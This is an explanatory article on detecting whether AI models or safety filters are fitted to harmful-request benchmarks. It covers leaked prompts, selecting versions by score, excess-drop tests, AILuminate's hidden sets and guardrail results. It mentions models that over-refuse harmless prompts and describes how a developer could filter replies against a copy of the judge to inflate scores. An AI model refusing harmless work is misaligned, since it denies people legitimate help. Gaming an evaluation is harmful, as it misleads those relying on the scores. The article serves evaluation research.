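The effect of leaked safety prompts is harder to predict. Each programming problem has its own solution, so memorising one helps little with the next, but the right response to every item on a benchmark of harmful requests is to refuse. A model trained on those items may learn to refuse harmful requests in general, which would make it safer. It may also learn to refuse anything that looks similar, including harmless questions. Or it may improve only on that test set and prompts very like it, which is dataset-specific fitting. A leak is therefore a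 reason to test for fitting, but it doesn't prove that fitting occurred.

### How developers can fit a model to a test

The most direct way to fit a model to a test set is to train it on the test items, with a refusal as the target reply. A developer can search its training data for exact matches and remove them, but outsiders usually can't see that data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes a disclosure form to accompany published scores. The form allows "unknown" as an answer, because questioning a closed model can't establish that its training data was free of test items.

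Near-copies are harder to find, even for the developer. *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, reports that one training set in its comparison shares topics but no exact prompts with the test set. That check does not show how many training prompts closely paraphrase test prompts. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on rephrased test items. Filters that look for matching sequences of words can miss such items.

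A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its prompts, by using the score to choose between versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would refuse 95% of harmful requests in the long run. The developer tests them all on the same 400 prompts and releases the one with the best score. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 97% on average. On fresh prompts, it would fall back to about 95%. (This assumes that luck affects each version independently. Versions of one model tend to fail the same prompts, so the real gain would be smaller.)

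### What each explanation predicts

A model may rank higher on benchmark A than on benchmark B because it was fitted to A, or because of one of the causes discussed earlier, such as content, judges or over-refusal. A tester can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The tester could replace A's prompts with ones that no developer has seen but that match the originals in topic and difficulty, or have a single judge grade the replies to both benchmarks.

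| Why the model does better on A | On fresh prompts matched to A | With one judge for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| It trained on A's items | Advantage shrinks | Advantage persists |
| It trained on near-copies of A's items | Shrinks if the fresh prompts are worded differently, but may persist if they copy A's style | Persists |
| Its developer chose the version that scored best on A | Shrinks, usually by a few points at most | Persists |
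| A and B have different content | Persists | Persists |
| A's judge is lenient toward the model | Persists if A's judge grades them | Vanishes |
| It over-refuses prompts in A's style | Persists, and the model also refuses harmless prompts in that style | Persists |

New prompts that closely imitate A's style can't reveal that a model was fitted to that style. Prompts in a different style can, but they may also be harder or less clearly harmful, as in the experiment that removed alarming words from HarmBench and AdvBench. It is best to use both. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of changes that leave the task the same before scoring, then reporting scores and their intervals for both the original and changed items. They treat a gap larger than chance would explain as evidence of this kind of fitting, but not proof.

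### Why rank correlations can't settle the question

Low agreement between two benchmarks isn't enough to show that a model was fitted to one of them, because all the other explanations in the table also produce low agreement. Differences on single items can also be misleading. Some HarmBench items seemed to favour OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which could suggest training on particular prompts, but most of these items no longer stood out when Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each type of request.

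High agreement doesn't rule out fitting either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but both benchmarks build on earlier collections of harmful requests. Training on those collections could raise a model's score on both. A developer could also fit a model to each benchmark separately. If every developer fitted its models to HarmBench to the same degree, HarmBench scores would rise, but the models' ranking would stay much the same.

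A single fitted model also has little effect on the correlation in a large panel. Suppose two benchmarks rank 134 models identically, except that one model is the safest on the first and the least safe on the second. That model creates 133 discordant pairs out of 8,911, which lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to only 0.97. Anyone who suspects a particular model therefore has to test it on fresh prompts.

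### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tester has 400 public prompts, writes 400 new ones to match them, and runs a suspect model and a panel of other models on both sets.

| | Refused, public prompts | Refused, fresh prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 98% | 86% | 12 points |
| Panel median | 95% | 92% | 3 points |

The panel's drop suggests that the fresh prompts are slightly harder. Subtracting it gives the excess drop:

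(98 − 86) − (95 − 92) = 9 points

The suspect model's own drop has a standard error of

√(0.98 × 0.02/400 + 0.86 × 0.14/400) = 0.019

or about 1.9 points. A 95% interval for that drop runs from about 8 to 16 points, well above the panel's 3.

The tester should also check the drop in log-odds. The panel's fall from 95% to 92% is a change of about 0.5 in log-odds. The same change would lower the suspect model only from 98% to 96.7%. The model is at 86%, nearly 11 points below that, so the excess drop looks larger on this scale.

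Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the 1.9 points don't cover every source of error, such as uncertainty in the panel median. Because all the models answer the same prompts, some of the luck is shared and cancels out, so the tester would need to resample the prompts for the whole panel to get a proper interval for the 9 points. If the tester picked the model because it ranked first on the public set, some of its 98% is probably luck, but probably not much, because the standard error is only 0.7 points. Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will show a smaller gap by chance. Among 80 typical models with no fitting, about one would show an excess drop of 4 points or more.

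One reply per prompt is enough for this comparison, but not for claims about individual prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran Qwen 2.5 7B on AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts. The number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 with five replies per prompt to 1,554 with 150, although the overall failure rate barely changed. So a model that refuses a public prompt once and fails a similar fresh prompt once may be equally likely to fail either one.

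The biggest uncertainty is how well the fresh set matches the public one. The panel corrects for prompts that are harder for all models, but not for prompts that are harder mainly for the suspect model. If the fresh set contains more phishing requests and this model handles phishing badly, it will show an excess drop even if it wasn't fitted to the public set. It would help to compare the two sets topic by topic and to test older models whose training ended before the public prompts appeared. Those models can't have seen either set, so a large drop among them would suggest the match is poor.

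### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

The most reliable way to match two sets is to write one large pool of prompts and split it at random before publishing any of them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons did this for its safety benchmark. Three main suppliers wrote the prompts, which cover 12 hazard categories. MLCommons then randomly drew a practice set and an official set from the pool, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per category. A tenth of the practice set is public and developers can request the rest, but the official set is secret.

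Comparing a model's scores on the two sets would be a sensitive test for training on the practice items. If a model replies safely to 98% of the prompts in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so a gap of half a point would be noticeable. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because MLCommons let suppliers write some prompts as variants of one original.

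There appears to be no published comparison of this kind. MLCommons publishes grades from the official test. It also offers an online practice test, which uses its private judge and about half of the full prompt set. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can use the practice results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name.

Some kinds of fitting would go undetected even if the two scores matched perfectly. A random split can put variants of the same original prompt in both sets, so a model trained on the practice set may have seen near-copies of official prompts. The suppliers' phrasing habits also appear in both sets, so a developer that fitted its model to those habits would raise both scores, and the gap between them would stay near zero.

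MLCommons makes a fine distinction between preparing for its benchmark and fitting a system to it. It offers an offline practice test for "iterative in-house alignment" to the benchmark, but Ghosh and colleagues report that the licence for the sample prompts prohibits training on them. The rules also discourage any technique likely to raise the score without a matching improvement in safety. For example, a developer may not study the topics in the hazard categories and tune its system to refuse questions about them selectively. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban, but MLCommons relies partly on periodic declarations from developers to enforce them.

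Choosing between versions by their practice scores is harder to forbid, but a larger benchmark reduces what a developer can gain from luck. In the example with 20 equally safe versions, the highest-scoring one would gain about 2 points on 400 prompts and about 0.4 points on 12,000.

A developer could also fit its system to the judge. With a copy of AILuminate's judge, the developer could filter out any reply the judge would mark as unsafe. The system would get a perfect score while still letting through harmful replies that the judge misses. Ghosh and colleagues keep the exact models in the judge secret for this reason. Grading the replies with a different judge would expose this kind of fitting, but testing with new prompts would not.

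### Public and new prompts for safety filters

Safety filters are programs that screen requests before they reach a chat model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 public harmful prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. It fell from first to fifth among the nine filters for which Young reports both figures.

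The public set has about 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has ten. A filter that lets almost everything through does well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls when a set has fewer of them. The last two columns of the table, calculated from Young's published rates, remove this effect. They give ranges because they allow for any result on the ten new harmless prompts.

| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts only | Harmful new prompts only |
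|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard 3 8B catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard still drops roughly 35 points more than the median filter, a much larger gap than in the invented example.

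This is still weak evidence of fitting, because the new harmful prompts differ from the public ones in style and difficulty. Most of the public prompts are openly harmful requests or known jailbreaks, while many of the new ones present the request as business or academic work. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a hard new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information. Many people would ask that for innocent reasons, so a filter may be right to allow it.

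Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may be overfitted to public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it was trained on their prompts and that the change in style could explain the gap. A stronger test would present the public requests as business or academic work and state the new ones bluntly. If Qwen3Guard missed the reworded public requests as often as the new ones, the cause would be style. If it still caught most of them, overfitting to those particular requests would be more likely.

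### Training on one set and testing on others

Researchers can study fitting directly by training an open model on one set of harmful prompts and testing it on others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on controlling what a model refuses, measures refusals of political prompts and uses HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak as broader tests. On these tests, one program labels unsafe content and another labels refusals in the same replies. A separate held-out set pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, which can show whether a model refuses a whole subject or only the harmful requests within it.

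A model trained carelessly on leaked test prompts might learn to refuse most requests that look sensitive. It would then score as safe on all the harmful-request benchmarks, and only tests with similar but harmless prompts would show that it refuses too much.

Developers usually mix harmless examples into safety training to prevent over-refusal, and a model trained that way might learn a narrower rule that carries over less well to other prompts. Testing this requires held-out prompts from the training sources and prompts from unfamiliar sources. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which aims to reduce over-refusal, uses both. It trains on harmful, harmless and borderline prompts, then tests on held-out questions from XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard and PHTest and on two unfamiliar collections, OKTest and CoCoNot. If a model improved on the held-out XSTest questions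 but not on OKTest, it would probably have learned XSTest's style.

Researchers could follow the same plan to study fitting to HarmBench. They would train one copy of an open model on half of HarmBench and another on the same number of prompts from a different source, then test both on the other half of HarmBench, on SORRY-Bench and on harmless prompts. They would also need to repeat the training with several random seeds, as *HARC* did with three, because two runs on the same data can produce different models.

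No published study appears to show that a named production chat model was fitted to a particular harmful-request benchmark, and few researchers have the means to look for such fitting. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found large differences in refusal between released models but couldn't trace the causes because the developers don't disclose their safety-training data. Its main analysis therefore uses base models, whose training the researchers can control. Outsiders can still compare a model's responses to public and fresh prompts without seeing any training data, but they need well-matched prompts, which take a lot of work to write.

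### Do unpublished test sets solve the problem?

Keeping prompts secret prevents developers from training on them, at least at first. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admissions test, which keeps its questions confidential but publishes its specifications and studies of its validity. They recommend the same arrangement for AI benchmarks but note that it is harder to maintain. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send every prompt to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it.

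A new method removes that step. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot, announced by Google in August, in which a version of Gemini Flash Lite answers confidential prompts inside a secure computing environment. Google can't see the prompts, and the evaluators can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute are among the partners. The environment runs on Google's own cloud, so evaluators have to rely on cryptographic checks that it works as described.

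Keeping a test set secret protects only against direct leaks. Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test can still be too familiar to a model if its prompts follow a pattern common in training data. Safety prompts may be especially prone to this, because many benchmarks contain short, blunt requests about the same crimes.

Secret test sets also become less reliable with repeated use, because each time a developer uses a score to choose the next version, the choice depends a little more on that particular set. Ghosh and colleagues have reserve prompts to rotate into the official set and plan to compare results on new and old items, which is a version of the excess-drop test. They say they don't search the internet for leaked official prompts, so a leak might go unnoticed until scores on the old and new items diverge.

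The greater drawback of a secret benchmark is that outsiders can't check it. Stewart and colleagues found the problem with HarmBench's copyright items only because HELM publishes a score for every item. With a secret benchmark, users have to trust the organisation that runs it to find ambiguous prompts, wrong labels and unbalanced subjects. Truong and colleagues add that this organisation may have a conflict of interest if it also sells services to the companies it ranks.

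MLCommons could reduce this problem without revealing the prompts by grading every model on both the practice and official sets with its private judge and publishing the two scores side by side. A model that did clearly better on the practice set would deserve further testing, which outsiders could begin using the practice prompts, since they can already request them.
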